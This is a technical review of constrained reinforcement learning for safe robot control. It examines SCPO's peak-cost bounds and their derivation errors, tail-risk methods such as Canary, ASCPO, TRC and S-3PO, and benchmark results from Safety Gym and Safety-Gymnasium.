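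Zhao and colleagues remedy this by randomly discarding zero targets until there are as many zeros as non-zeros. They tested the remedy on a drone that must fly past eight spherical hazards to reach a goal in the air. The drone earned more reward with sub-sampling than without it, and its cost was lower, converging to near zero. The evidence is learning curves from a single task, so it supports the remedy but doesn't establish how much other robots need it.

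Sub-sampling also changes what the network learns, because the discarded zeros were real outcomes. Suppose that 10 per cent of all targets are non-zero and that a new peak, when it comes, adds 0.5. With a squared-error fit, the network learns the average of the targets that remain:

| Chance of a new peak from a state | True value | Fitted value after sub-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.04 |
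| 10% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fitted values are too high wherever the outcome is uncertain. Policy updates depend on differences between states, so this bias does not simply make the policy more cautious. Sub-sampling widens the gap in fitted value between a 1 per cent and a 50 per cent risk of violation, but narrows the gap between a 50 per cent risk and a certain violation.

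Zhao and colleagues also tried repeating the non-zero targets instead of discarding zeros, but saw no promising results. This is surprising, because both approaches give zero and non-zero targets equal weight. Sub-sampling may therefore help partly for reasons other than balance, such as the smaller amount of data in each fit.

### The measured tightness of the bound

To check the bound during training, Zhao and colleagues also plotted the true expected peak alongside the surrogate value computed from the previous policy, on a task in which a point robot must avoid eight hazards. The true value ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. Early in training the surrogate was sometimes below the true value, which they attribute to approximation errors. Afterwards it stayed about 0.001 above the true value, which they take as evidence that the bound is tight.

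The plotted curve probably doesn't include the whole bound. With N = 1,000 and the δ of 0.02 used in the experiments, the slack 2Nε_D·√(δ/2) is 200ε_D, so ε_D could be at most 0.000005 for the slack to add no more than 0.001. Suppose a robot at the edge of a zone is equally likely to drive in or go round, and driving in raises the expected peak by 0.02. Even a shift to 57–43 gives an ε_D of 0.0014, which is 280 times that limit. If the robot reached its goal early and N were only 100, the slack in this example would still be 0.028.

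The plot more plausibly shows that the surrogate predicts the next policy's peak to within 2 to 10 per cent on this task. This is useful evidence for the practical algorithm, which relies on the surrogate at every update, but it does not show that the worst-case term is small.

### Whether the current policy is a candidate

The remaining points, about the current policy, the limit of zero and the two steps in the proofs, come from independent checks of the published formulas. Zhao and colleagues do not report them.

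CPO's penalised update always has a solution when the current policy is within its limit, since keeping that policy adds no penalty. SCPO's slack seems to differ, because it contains the trust region's fixed size δ instead of the distance moved. If the slack were constant, even a policy that met its limit could violate the constraint.

In the exact update, the slack varies with the candidate policy, because the paper defines ε_D by the average advantage under that policy's actions. A policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so for the current policy the slack is zero and the constraint reduces to J_D(π_k) ≤ w. The exact update therefore has a solution whenever the current policy meets its limit, as in CPO's penalised version.

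Its steps can still be very small. If the expected peak is 0.05 below the limit and the surrogate cost does not change, a slack of 200ε_D requires ε_D to be at most 0.00025. The permitted change in behaviour shrinks further as the policy approaches the limit.

The practical algorithm needs a single value of c before it knows the candidate, so it treats the slack as a constant. A current policy within its limit then fails the constraint unless its margin is at least 200ε_D, a problem the exact update avoids. If no cost exceeds 1, an ε_D above 0.005 makes the slack larger than any possible peak, and the linearised problem will often trigger recovery even though the policy was safe.

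### A limit of zero

The experiments set the cost limit to zero for every constrained method. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so a policy that satisfied SCPO's constraint would have to avoid every hazard in every episode.

A policy for continuous controls usually draws its actions from a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every range of actions. If the robot could drive into a hazard zone, it will occasionally do so. Its expected peak cost may be tiny, but it is above zero, so the policy can never satisfy the exact constraint. The exact update therefore has no solution, and Proposition 1 does not apply to any update in the experiments. The linearised problem can still have a solution, because a linear prediction of the cost may reach zero even though the true cost cannot.

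The slack makes the practical problem harder. When w = 0, c is at least as large as the slack, so a slack of 200ε_D would put most updates into recovery, which ignores reward. Yet the trained robots reached their goals, with returns close to those of unconstrained TRPO, which suggests that the program used a small slack or none. The paper gives no value for ε_D. Its table of settings lists a target cost of zero and, for CPO and SCPO only, a "cost reduction" of zero, which the paper does not explain.

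If the slack was zero, SCPO enforced only the surrogate constraint, as CPO does. Its guarantee would then resemble CPO's, bounding the expected peak by w + 200ε_D if δ covers a whole episode.

With a limit of zero, a peak constraint and a cumulative constraint also allow the same policies, so good results at that limit cannot show that a peak constraint is the better specification. SCPO can still train differently, because its cost gradient counts new peaks, does not discount late ones and comes from a sub-sampled critic. In 2023, He, Zhao and Liu had already observed that constrained methods fail to reach zero violations even with a limit of zero. Their method, AutoCost, automatically searches for a better cost function, which also changes the training signal but keeps the goal of zero violations.

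### From single steps to whole episodes

To get from Theorem 1 to the update, Zhao and colleagues replace total variation with KL divergence by claiming that

S[D_TV] ≤ √(S[D_KL]/2)

This inequality would hold if S were an average, but S is a sum whose weights add up to N, so the right side needs an extra factor of √N. Suppose the new policy shifts from 50–50 to 57–43 between two actions in every state of a 1,000-step episode. S[D_TV] is then 70 and S[D_KL] is about 9.8. The claimed inequality would require S[D_TV] to be at most about 2.2. Multiplying that bound by √1,000 raises it to about 70.

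The paper's next formula puts the slack inside the sum over states, which multiplies the slack by N and more than compensates for the missing factor. The update does not follow from that formula because it puts the slack outside the sum.

The update's constraint can still be justified by comparing whole episodes instead of single states. The KL divergence between the episodes that two policies produce is the sum of the policies' divergences over the steps, which is S[D_KL]. If this is at most δ, then by Pinsker's inequality the two policies' probabilities for any event in an episode differ by at most √(δ/2). Being in a particular set of states at step t is such an event. Each step therefore adds at most 2ε_D·√(δ/2) to the surrogate's error, and N steps add at most 2Nε_D·√(δ/2), which equals the slack in the update. This calculation requires the old policy to come first in the divergence,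 whereas SCPO puts the new one first, but the two divergences are nearly equal when the policy changes little in every state.

The same argument settles a discrepancy in Proposition 2. The appendix derives it from a bound with two factors of 1/(1−γ), like CPO's. Substituting the trust region into that bound gives

J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k) − √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)²

but the proposition has only one factor of 1−γ in the denominator. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, it allows the return to fall by about 20ε, while the appendix's inequality supports only 1,980ε. That is weaker than the 100ε that follows from the Kakade–Langford identity alone.

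Comparing whole episodes supports the smaller figure. The state distributions at each step differ by at most √(2δ) in summed absolute difference and are identical at the first step. The discount weights of the later steps add up to at most γ/(1−γ), which gives the printed formula. The proposition can therefore be true even though its proof does not establish it.

It also needs the current policy to be within its limit. The published proof leaves out the cost constraint, so it has the same gap as the corresponding result for CPO.

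Both repaired arguments require δ to limit the divergence summed over an episode, but in practice SCPO follows TRPO and limits the average divergence per step. With δ = 0.02 and 1,000 steps, the sum can reach 20. Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound of 3.2 on how much an event's probability can change between the old and new policies, which is no restriction because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Keeping the sum to 0.02 would require an average of at most 0.00002, a thousandth of the value in the experiments.

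With steps that small, the simpler bound based on the range of the peak would also become informative. The expected peak could rise by at most C_max·√(0.02/2), or a tenth of the highest possible cost, per update, and calculating this limit wouldn't require knowing ε_D. At the step sizes used, however, none of these bounds rules out the highest possible peak.

Later versions of the paper do not correct the derivations. The revised text still has a single factor of 1−γ in Proposition 2, and the journal version of *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same update, step from total variation to KL divergence, and recovery rule.

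### Safety outside the guarantee

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in expectation and that a deployed policy can still violate its constraints. They add that reaching zero violations takes careful tuning of the network, the learning rate and the cost limit. For safety-critical uses, they strongly recommend a separate safety monitor, such as one that restricts the robot's controls.

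*Learn With Imagination* (2023), a follow-up to SCPO, helps training by adding a monitor that uses a simulator or a learned network to predict the result of an action. The goal is a policy that stays safe after training, when the monitor and its model are no longer available. The monitor requires the kind of prior knowledge that SCPO was designed to do without, and the method assumes that the model matches the real environment exactly.

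## Constraints on the tail of the cost distribution

SCPO limits the expected peak cost of an episode, which can be low even if a few episodes have a high cost. Suppose the wheeled robot has a peak cost of 1 in one of every 100 episodes and avoids every hazard in the other 99. Its expected peak cost is 0.01. A robot that reaches a peak of 0.01 in every episode has the same expected peak cost, so SCPO's limit does not distinguish between the two.

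Two measures from finance describe the upper tail. Value at risk (VaR) at level p is the lowest cost exceeded in at most a share p of episodes, so keeping it at or below d means the cost exceeds d with probability at most p. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst share p of episodes. For the robot with the rare disaster, at p = 0.01, VaR is 0 and CVaR is 1. VaR would still be 0 if the disaster cost 1,000, because VaR does not depend on how large the costs above it are. CVaR is never below VaR, so a limit on CVaR also limits VaR.

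### From a mean and a variance to a probability

Tail probabilities are hard to estimate from a batch of data, but means and variances are easier. Cantelli's inequality connects them. For a cost X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any λ > 0,

P(X − μ ≥ λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²)

Setting the right side to p and solving for λ gives λ = σ√(1/p − 1). With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and p = 0.1, the square root is 3 and λ is 15. At most one episode in ten can therefore have a cost of 25 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution.

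If the costs were normally distributed, only about one episode in 740 would reach 25. But any tighter bound that uses only the mean and variance would fail for some distributions. For example, the peak cost of the robot with the rare disaster has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0995. At p = 0.01 the inequality gives a threshold of 1, which the robot reaches in exactly one episode in a hundred.

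### Canary: a limit on the total cost

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, build the inequality into CPO. Their method, Canary, requires

(1/p − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)² and μ ≤ d

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the sign of the difference between the mean and the limit. With a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 5, a limit of 25 and p = 0.1, the first condition holds (225 ≤ 625) even though the average cost is double the limit.

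CPO can predict the mean cost of a new policy. The variance also requires the mean of the squared total cost, which is not a sum of separate step costs. Canary rewrites the square as a sum over steps by adding y, the cost so far, to the state, much as SCPO adds the highest cost so far. Ignoring discounting, a step with cost c adds c² + 2yc to the square. For costs of 1, 2 and 3, the additions are 1, 8 and 27, which make 36, the square of 6. Canary then estimates advantages for both the cost and the squared cost, and uses CPO's update with two linear constraints.

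When no step in the trust region can bring the mean cost within the limit, Canary only lowers the mean. If some step can meet the limit but none can also meet the Cantelli condition, Canary reduces the violation of that condition while keeping the mean within the limit.

Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound. The slack still contains the factor √(2δ)·γ/(1−γ)², and it multiplies the error in the squared cost by 1/p − 1, which is 49 at p = 0.02. Their experiments do not discount costs (γ = 1), which makes the bound infinite.

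A more direct approach would give each episode a cost of 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, then run CPO on that cost. But with 200 episodes and a violation rate of 2 per cent, the estimate would depend on only about four episodes, as would an estimate of CVaR at the same level. Canary uses every episode with a non-zero cost. Under several regularity assumptions, Tangri and Calliess prove that the relative noise in the other two estimates grows without limit as violations become rarer, while Canary's stays bounded. This advantage requires frequent non-zero costs. In the opening example, only one episode in a hundred has any cost, so Canary would have no more data than the other two methods.

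### ASCPO: a limit on the peak

Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (ASCPO), from Zhao and colleagues, applies the same inequality to SCPO's peak cost. Let E be the expected peak and V its variance. The constraint is

E + kV ≤ w

With λ = kV, Cantelli's inequality gives a probability of at most 1/(k²V + 1) that the peak exceeds E + kV. Zhao and colleagues then replace V with ψ, the smallest variance any policy can have, and state the confidence as 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1).

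Using the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the confidence for a given k depend on the variance. For a mean of 10 and a variance of 25, k = 0.6 gives the same threshold as before, 25, with 90 per cent confidence. If the variance falls to 1, the same k gives a threshold of 10.6 and only 26 per cent confidence.

The experiments used k = 7. For pillars, the peak is either 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25 and the guaranteed confidence is at most 92 per cent. It reaches 92 per cent only if half of all episodes contain a collision. For the robot with one disaster in a hundred episodes, the guaranteed confidence is 33 per cent. A policy that never incurs a cost has zero variance, which would make both ψ and the guaranteed confidence zero. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that ψ is positive.

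The constraint distinguishes the two robots from the opening example. With k = 7, the robot with a constant peak scores 0.01, and the one with the rare disaster scores 0.079. When peaks are 0 or 1 and collisions are rare, E + 7V is about eight times the collision probability. For pillars, ASCPO's constraint is therefore close to SCPO's with a limit one-eighth as high.

Zhao and colleagues split the variance of an episode's peak cost into two parts so that they can limit it for a policy that has not run yet. The first part is the average variance among episodes that begin in the same state, and the second is the variance between the average peaks of different starting states. If half the episodes start near a hazard and peak at 0.4, while the rest start far away and peak at 0, the second part is 0.04 even if nothing else is random.

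The first part sums the contributions from the randomness of each transition, and the proof bounds how much the new policy can change each one. The second part equals the average squared value of the starting states minus the square of the overall mean. The proof bounds this part using bounds on how far any starting state's value can change and how low the overall mean can fall.

The resulting bounds are too loose to use directly. The bound on the first part includes twice the largest transition variance for every step of the episode, even if the policy does not change. Suppose that in one state the peak is equally likely to rise by 0.1 or stay the same at the next transition, which gives a variance of 0.0025. Over 1,000 steps the extra term comes to 5, and multiplying by k = 7 gives 35, although no peak in the pillar tasks can exceed 1.

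The bound on a starting state's value also has a sign error. Its term for the change in visited states is proportional to H(1−H), where H is the episode length, so a larger policy change would appear to lower the bound. The argument in the proof supports H(H−1), which is about a million when H is 1,000.

In practice ASCPO replaces two of the hardest quantities with tuned constants, and some maxima over states with averages. The high-probability theorem does not cover this version.

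Zhao and colleagues tested it on 19 GUARD tasks with seven robots and a cost limit of zero. As in the SCPO experiments, this limit allows the same policies whichever constraint the method uses, but the variance term can still change the training signal by giving more weight to differences between episodes.

ASCPO brought the cost close to zero faster than SCPO, CPO and two methods that constrain CVaR. The most direct evidence about the tail comes from four tasks on which Zhao and colleagues ran the trained policies for 30,000 steps with each of three seeds. ASCPO had the lowest average episode cost and also limited the highest costs. Some of the improvement comes from the critic, which predicts how much further the peak cost will rise in an episode. That amount cannot grow as the episode continues, so ASCPO penalises predictions that rise. In a separate test on four tasks, this penalty lowered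 the cost sooner.

### TRC: a limit on the mean of the worst episodes

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, constrain the CVaR of the discounted total cost. Their method, Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk (TRC), assumes that this total is normally distributed, which gives

CVaR = μ + σ·φ(z)/p

where φ is the normal density and z is the standard score that a share p of a normal distribution exceeds. At p = 0.125, the level in the experiments, CVaR is the mean plus 1.65 standard deviations. For a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, that is 18.2.

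Like Canary, TRC learns a critic for the squared cost and uses surrogates for the mean and variance. Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, then drop its divergence term because it would make the steps too small. That term is divided by the standard deviation of the new policy's cost, so the bound becomes useless as costs become predictable. If no step in the trust region meets the constraint, TRC ignores reward and lowers the CVaR estimate, similar to CPO's recovery step.

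The assumption that costs are normally distributed can be badly wrong far out in the tail. Tangri and Calliess trained a simulated ant to run on a limited energy budget, and the cost limit ended up about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, roughly one episode in a billion would violate the limit, but the measured rate was about two in a thousand.

At moderate levels of p, the normal formula can underestimate or overestimate the CVaR. For the robot with the rare disaster, the formula gives 0.28 at p = 0.01, when the true CVaR is 1. At p = 0.125 it gives 0.17, which is too cautious because the true value is 0.08.

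Kim and Oh trained three Safety Gym robots to reach goals among eight hazards, using five seeds and a limit of 0.025 per step. TRC's measured CVaR was between 0.016 and 0.019, while CPO's was between 0.041 and 0.058, even though they reported the best of three limits for CPO. But they calculated CVaR from the mean and variance with the same Gaussian formula, so this check could miss a heavy tail.

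A test on a real wheeled robot, the Jackal, does not depend on the formula. The robot used policies trained in simulation, without further learning. TRC had no collisions in ten runs and CPO had four. Ten runs are few, though, because a policy that crashes in 10 per cent of runs would complete all ten safely about 35 per cent of the time.

### S-3PO: learning from violations that did not happen

Canary, ASCPO, TRC and SCPO learn about danger by incurring costs, which is why SCPO cannot guarantee training without violations. Safe Set Guided State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (S-3PO), the method in *Learn With Imagination*, avoids violations during training by using the safety monitor from the previous section to filter out unsafe actions before the robot takes them. The monitor requires an exact, deterministic model of the robot's motion.

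A safety index, written here as Φ, combines the distance to an obstacle with how quickly that distance is changing. A value above zero signals danger. When the policy proposes an action a, the filter calculates Φ for the state that would follow. If that value is too high, the filter substitutes a*, the closest action that either lowers Φ by a set amount or keeps it at or below zero. The policy then receives an imaginary cost:

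imaginary cost = Φ after a − Φ after a*

Suppose the robot's policy chooses an action that steers towards a hazard zone, and Φ would be 0.3 after that action and 0 after the filter's action. The robot takes the filter's action and stays out of the zone, but the policy still incurs a cost of 0.3.

S-3PO applies SCPO's update to the highest imaginary cost of the episode, with a limit of zero. *Learn With Imagination* proves that if the imaginary cost is zero throughout an episode, the robot would follow the same safe path without the filter. The proof requires this cost to be exactly zero. If the policy still relies on the filter occasionally, removing the filter can take the robot into states it never visited in training.

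The filter's guarantee holds only if time steps are extremely short, at most one obstacle is close enough to matter at a time, and the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate within set bounds. The experiments included a swimmer, a four-legged ant and layouts with eight hazards, which may not meet these conditions, so the absence of violations in those tasks is an experimental result.

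On the four tasks shown, S-3PO had no violations during training, which lasted 200 rounds of 30,000 steps. After each round, the policy ran for 10,000 steps without the filter, and its average episode cost fell close to zero. The filter also intervened less and less often, whereas TRPO with the same filter continued to depend on it. On one task, using the size of the correction as the cost gave a higher cost rate than using the imaginary cost. This is plausible, since a small turn of the wheels can prevent a serious collision.

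S-3PO's guarantee requires an exact model, which limits its value, because a robot with an exact simulator could train entirely in simulation, where violations do no harm. The filter would be most useful on a real robot whose model is reliable for one step but becomes inaccurate over a whole episode, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

### How much return a tighter tail costs

The constraints differ greatly in the room they demand. For a policy with a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, these are the lowest limits that it would satisfy:

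| Level p | VaR, normal costs | CVaR, normal costs (TRC) | Cantelli (Canary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.4 | 18.8 | 25 |
| 2% | 20.3 | 22.1 | 45 |
| 1% | 21.6 | 23.3 | 59.7 |

With a limit of 45, a level of 2 per cent and the same standard deviation, TRC would allow a mean cost of about 33 and Canary only 10. If reward depends on taking risks, a policy trained with Canary would earn considerably less of it.

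Tangri and Calliess measured the price on three tasks: the ant with its energy budget, a point robot among hazards, and a small grid with icy tiles. Each method ran with 30 seeds and was supposed to exceed the cost limit in at most 2 per cent of episodes. Each entry gives the violation rate and then the return, both averaged over the second half of training:

| Method | Ant | Point robot | Ice grid |
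|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| CPO on the violation rate | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| PPO, no constraint | 69%, 1,321 | 51%, 69.0 | 31%, 1.00 |

On the ice grid, Canary's return was 28 per cent lower than the CVaR method's, but 87 per cent of its seeds met the target, compared with 53 per cent for the CVaR method. On the point robot, 87 per cent of seeds met the target under both methods, so Canary had a lower return and was no more reliable by that measure. The gap in return there is uncertain because the CVaR method's average has a standard error of 2.0. The evidence for Canary is clearest on the ant, where all of its seeds met the target and none of the CVaR method's did.

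Much of Canary's caution comes from Cantelli's inequality. On the ant and the point robot, no seed satisfied the Cantelli condition on average in the second half of training, yet most kept their violation rate below the 2 per cent target. In a test on the ice grid, violation rates settled at a quarter to a half of the chosen p. Raising p until the measured rate reached the real target would probably recover some return, but it would lose the assurance that holds for any distribution.

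A tighter tail does not always reduce the return. On the Jackal, TRC had a return of 12.5 and CPO 3.2, partly because a collision ended the episode. WCSAC, an off-policy method that also limits CVaR, had no collisions but a return of −0.6. Kim and Oh suggest that early violations drove up its penalty multiplier and made it too cautious, so how a method enforces the limit can matter as much as the limit itself. For the simulated robots, their main table divides return by one plus the number of violations, which makes any loss of return hard to isolate.

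The ASCPO paper's summary score has a similar problem. It averages three ratios to TRPO, one for return and two that grow as cost falls. On the point robot's task with one hazard, SCPO's return was only 1.26, against 2.38 for TRPO, but its score works out at about 14.6 because its cost was so low. CPO kept the full return and scores about 1.7. ASCPO's lead on this score is therefore a poor guide to how much return it gives up, though its reward rises quickly on the tasks for which Zhao and colleagues plotted learning curves.

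S-3PO's curves show returns comparable to the other constrained methods. Its filter changes an action only when the safety index requires it, so how conservative it is depends largely on how the designer builds that index. None of the four papers runs all four methods on the same tasks, so we cannot rank the methods by the size of these trade-offs.

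## Benchmark results with a cumulative cost budget

Most of the papers that introduced these methods use their own tasks, cost limits and training lengths, so their results are hard to compare. Shared benchmarks standardize all three. They usually limit an episode's total undiscounted cost to an average of 25.

### Safety Gym

The first widely used benchmark was OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray et al., 2019), in which a simulated robot moves around a cluttered floor. It provides three robots. Point has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, so the agent must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each.

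Each robot has three tasks. In Goal, it must reach a marked area, which moves as soon as the robot arrives. In Button, it must press whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it must move a box into a marked area. The robot also earns reward for progress.

Among the obstacles, hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, vases slide when touched, pillars do not move, and gremlins move by themselves. In Button, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows unsafe behaviour on an average of 2.5 per cent of steps.

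Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels: no obstacles, some, and many. That makes 18 tasks with constraints. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route and has to rely on its sensors.

Achiam (2021) acknowledges in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the suite can test whether a learning procedure is well designed, but not whether a system is safe to deploy, because the suite's hazards are crude versions of those real robots face.

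### Three measures and their scale

Ray and colleagues record average episode return, average episode cost, and the cost rate over all of training. With 1,000-step episodes, a cost limit of 25 corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

To average over tasks, they divide the return and the cost rate by those of unconstrained PPO on the same task. For the episode cost, they count only the part above the limit:

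normalised violation = max(0, J_C − 25) / (PPO's J_C − 25)

A score of 0 means no cost above the limit, and a score of 1 means as much excess as PPO, which ignores the cost. The same score can therefore represent different amounts of excess cost. A score of 0.5, for example, means 25 above the limit if PPO's cost is 75, but 100 above if PPO's cost is 225. CPO scored 0.76 on the tasks with some obstacles and 0.43 on those with many, but the lower score may only reflect PPO's higher cost when there are many obstacles.

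Ray and colleagues also propose ranking any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it, whatever its return. Between two agents that meet it, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

### CPO against Lagrangian methods

Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms on all 18 tasks with three seeds each, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. Each entry gives the normalised return and then the normalised violation at the end of training:

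| Method | All 18 tasks | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09, 1.13 | 1.44, 0.98 | 1.16, 0.91 | 0.69, 1.51 |
| CPO | 0.78, 0.59 | 1.01, 0.35 | 0.79, 0.36 | 0.55, 1.07 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33, 0.02 | 0.57, 0.01 | 0.37, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24, 0.03 | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.37, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.02 |

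CPO exceeded the limit on almost every task, while both Lagrangian methods stayed close to it. CPO therefore ranks below them under the ranking rule, despite its much higher return. Its worst results were with Doggo, where it exceeded the limit by more than PPO did. Doggo accounts for 60 per cent of CPO's average violation.

The Lagrangian methods' low cost with Doggo is hardly a success either, because the robot earned almost no reward. It learned to walk and complete tasks with unconstrained PPO and TRPO, so the constraint caused the failure. Ray and colleagues conclude that the robot could not reliably learn to walk safely with any of the constrained methods they tried.

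These results contradict the CPO paper, in which CPO kept the cost near the limit on five tasks while a learned multiplier let it rise above the limit during training. Achiam co-wrote both papers, and his thesis presents Safety Gym as the benchmark that exposed CPO's limitations and prompted the work on PID Lagrangian methods.

The two papers disagree more about CPO than about learned multipliers, which usually ended within the limit in the CPO paper too.

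### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Recent comparisons mostly use Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023. It includes navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym and adds running tasks with a speed limit and no obstacles. In these, a simulated body such as an ant or a humanoid earns reward for distance and incurs a cost when it exceeds the limit. The OmniSafe library, from an overlapping group, implements many algorithms in a common framework, so differences in code affect comparisons less than when researchers write their own baselines for each paper.

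*CSPO* contains the newest large comparison. It ran 12 methods in OmniSafe on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Each entry gives the return and then the episode cost over the last fifth of training:

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | PointGoal | CarGoal | PointButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 3,232 at 24.5 | 6,497 at 18.0 | 23.8 at 23.7 | 27.1 at 24.0 | 10.2 at 24.4 |
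| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 at 24.3 | 6,415 at 25.5 | 21.8 at 22.0 | 27.7 at 26.8 | 9.1 at 24.1 |
| PID Lagrangian | 3,190 at 25.3 | 6,417 at 26.4 | 6.4 at 25.1 | 6.2 at 24.6 | 1.4 at 24.0 |
| CPO | 3,056 at 19.6 | 6,213 at 18.3 | 22.6 at 26.9 | 26.7 at 27.4 | 7.0 at 25.0 |
| C-TRPO | 3,043 at 18.0 | 5,451 at 15.9 | 19.3 at 24.8 | 23.1 at 28.3 | 6.5 at 28.9 |

On the running tasks, PCPO stayed within the cost limit but its agents ran slowly, with a return of 1,729 and a cost of 18.5 on Ant, and a return of 4,706 and a cost of 14.7 on Humanoid. On PointGoal, its return was 19.8, but its cost of 27.1 exceeded the limit.

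FOCOPS did badly on navigation, earning a reward of 15.6 on PointGoal and 20.8 on CarGoal, with a cost of about 31 on both. On HalfCheetah, however, it earned 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, 43 per cent more reward than CSPO's 2,008. CUP exceeded the cost limit on Ant (reward 2,840, cost 26.6) and on PointButton (reward 3.6, cost 30.1). Yang and colleagues reported in 2022 that CUP was effective on both reward and safety, but those early results did not carry over to these tasks.

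### Reading return and cost together

PPO-Lagrangian has the highest return on CarGoal in the table, 27.7, but its cost of 26.8 is above the limit. CSPO is better under the ranking rule, with a return of 27.1 and a cost of 24.0.

The rule is unreliable when differences are small, though. Over five seeds, the 95 per cent interval for PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarGoal is 26.8 ± 2.0, so its true average could be below 25. CPO's interval of 27.4 ± 0.6 is entirely above 25. On PointGoal, CSPO has a return of 23.8 and APPO, a Lagrangian method with an added quadratic penalty, has 23.1, but their intervals overlap, so either could have the higher true average.

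The results also depend on the type of average. *CSPO* reports interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarter of the values. This keeps one lucky run from inflating a return, but it can also remove the high-cost runs that matter most for safety. Suppose five runs end with costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 80. Their ordinary mean is 34.4, but without the highest and lowest values it is 24, and the method appears to meet a limit of 25.

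Authors also tend to know their own method best. *CSPO* used one value of its correction strength α for running and another for navigation, but lists a single set of settings for each competing method. Results can also depend on who runs the experiments. Milosevic and colleagues, who designed C-TRPO, found that its return was within about 0.5 of CPO's on each of four navigation tasks. In *CSPO*'s comparison, C-TRPO had a lower return than CPO on all four navigation tasks, by 3.2 on PointGoal and 3.6 on CarGoal. The two papers used different code and slightly different tasks, so both results may be correct. But when a method's own authors ran the baselines, a lead of a few per cent is weak evidence that the method is better.

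### Violations that a final cost hides

A policy can end training within the limit after exceeding it many times. On Ant, CSPO's final cost was 24.5, but *CSPO* reports an average of 123 violations per 500-epoch run, about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's 122. CSPO returned to the limit faster, in about 5 epochs compared with 14 for PPO-Lagrangian. The paper gives violation counts for six methods with a learned multiplier, and CSPO had the fewest of these on five of nine tasks. On Humanoid, however, it had 101 violations and CUP had 36.

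Milosevic and colleagues measure the size of violations as well. Their cost regret is the total excess over the limit during training, much like the sum that Stooke and colleagues used to test PID control. They compared ten methods on four navigation and four running tasks, again with five seeds and 10 million steps. These are the results for one task of each kind, with return, final cost and regret in that order:

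| Method | A navigation task | A running task |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 29.8, 23.1, 2,247 | 5,570, 16.2, 117 |
| C-TRPO | 30.3, 21.7, 1,466 | 5,513, 12.2, 186 |
| PCPO | 6.9, 15.8, 4,060 | 4,632, 9.4, 56 |
| P3O | 0.9, 13.1, 1,368 | 5,492, 4.2, 0 |
| FOCOPS | 24.7, 21.4, 6,032 | 5,420, 10.9, 873 |
| CUP | 27.6, 21.6, 4,775 | 5,678, 24.0, 509 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 34.6, 20.6, 4,890 | 5,327, 22.0, 1,110 |
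| PID Lagrangian | 8.1, 33.3, 2,574 | 5,877, 20.3, 914 |

On the navigation task, TRPO-Lagrangian produced the best trained policy, with the highest return and a lower final cost than CPO, but it accumulated more than twice CPO's regret during training. Of the two, TRPO-Lagrangian would be the better choice for a robot that trains in simulation before deployment, and CPO would be better for one that learns in the real world.

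Cost rate and regret can rank the same methods in opposite orders. A robot whose cost is always 24 has no regret at a limit of 25. One that alternates between 0 and 40 has a lower average cost, 20, but accumulates regret because it exceeds the limit half the time. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate because every unit of cost is an unsafe event, whether or not it falls above the limit, though they acknowledge that the cost rate does not penalise oscillation. Regret fits better when the limit marks a real boundary of acceptable risk, while the cost rate fits better when every collision does similar damage.

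### Why CPO did so badly in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's constraint violations to approximation errors. They infer that these errors were worse than in the CPO paper because their tasks were harder, but they did not test this, for instance by using larger batches or smaller steps.

Approximation error alone can't explain CPO's excess cost, because TRPO-Lagrangian also relies on estimated advantages and approximate trust-region steps. Gao and colleagues found that cost critics underestimated costs under both CPO and PID Lagrangian. But a learned multiplier eventually corrects for a persistent error, and CPO does not. This difference would explain a small, lasting excess, such as CPO's excess of about 2 on PointGoal and CarGoal in *CSPO*'s comparison.

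In Safety Gym, the excess was probably much larger. CPO's average violation score with the Point robot was 0.35, which would mean a cost about 18 above the limit on a task where PPO has a cost of 75.

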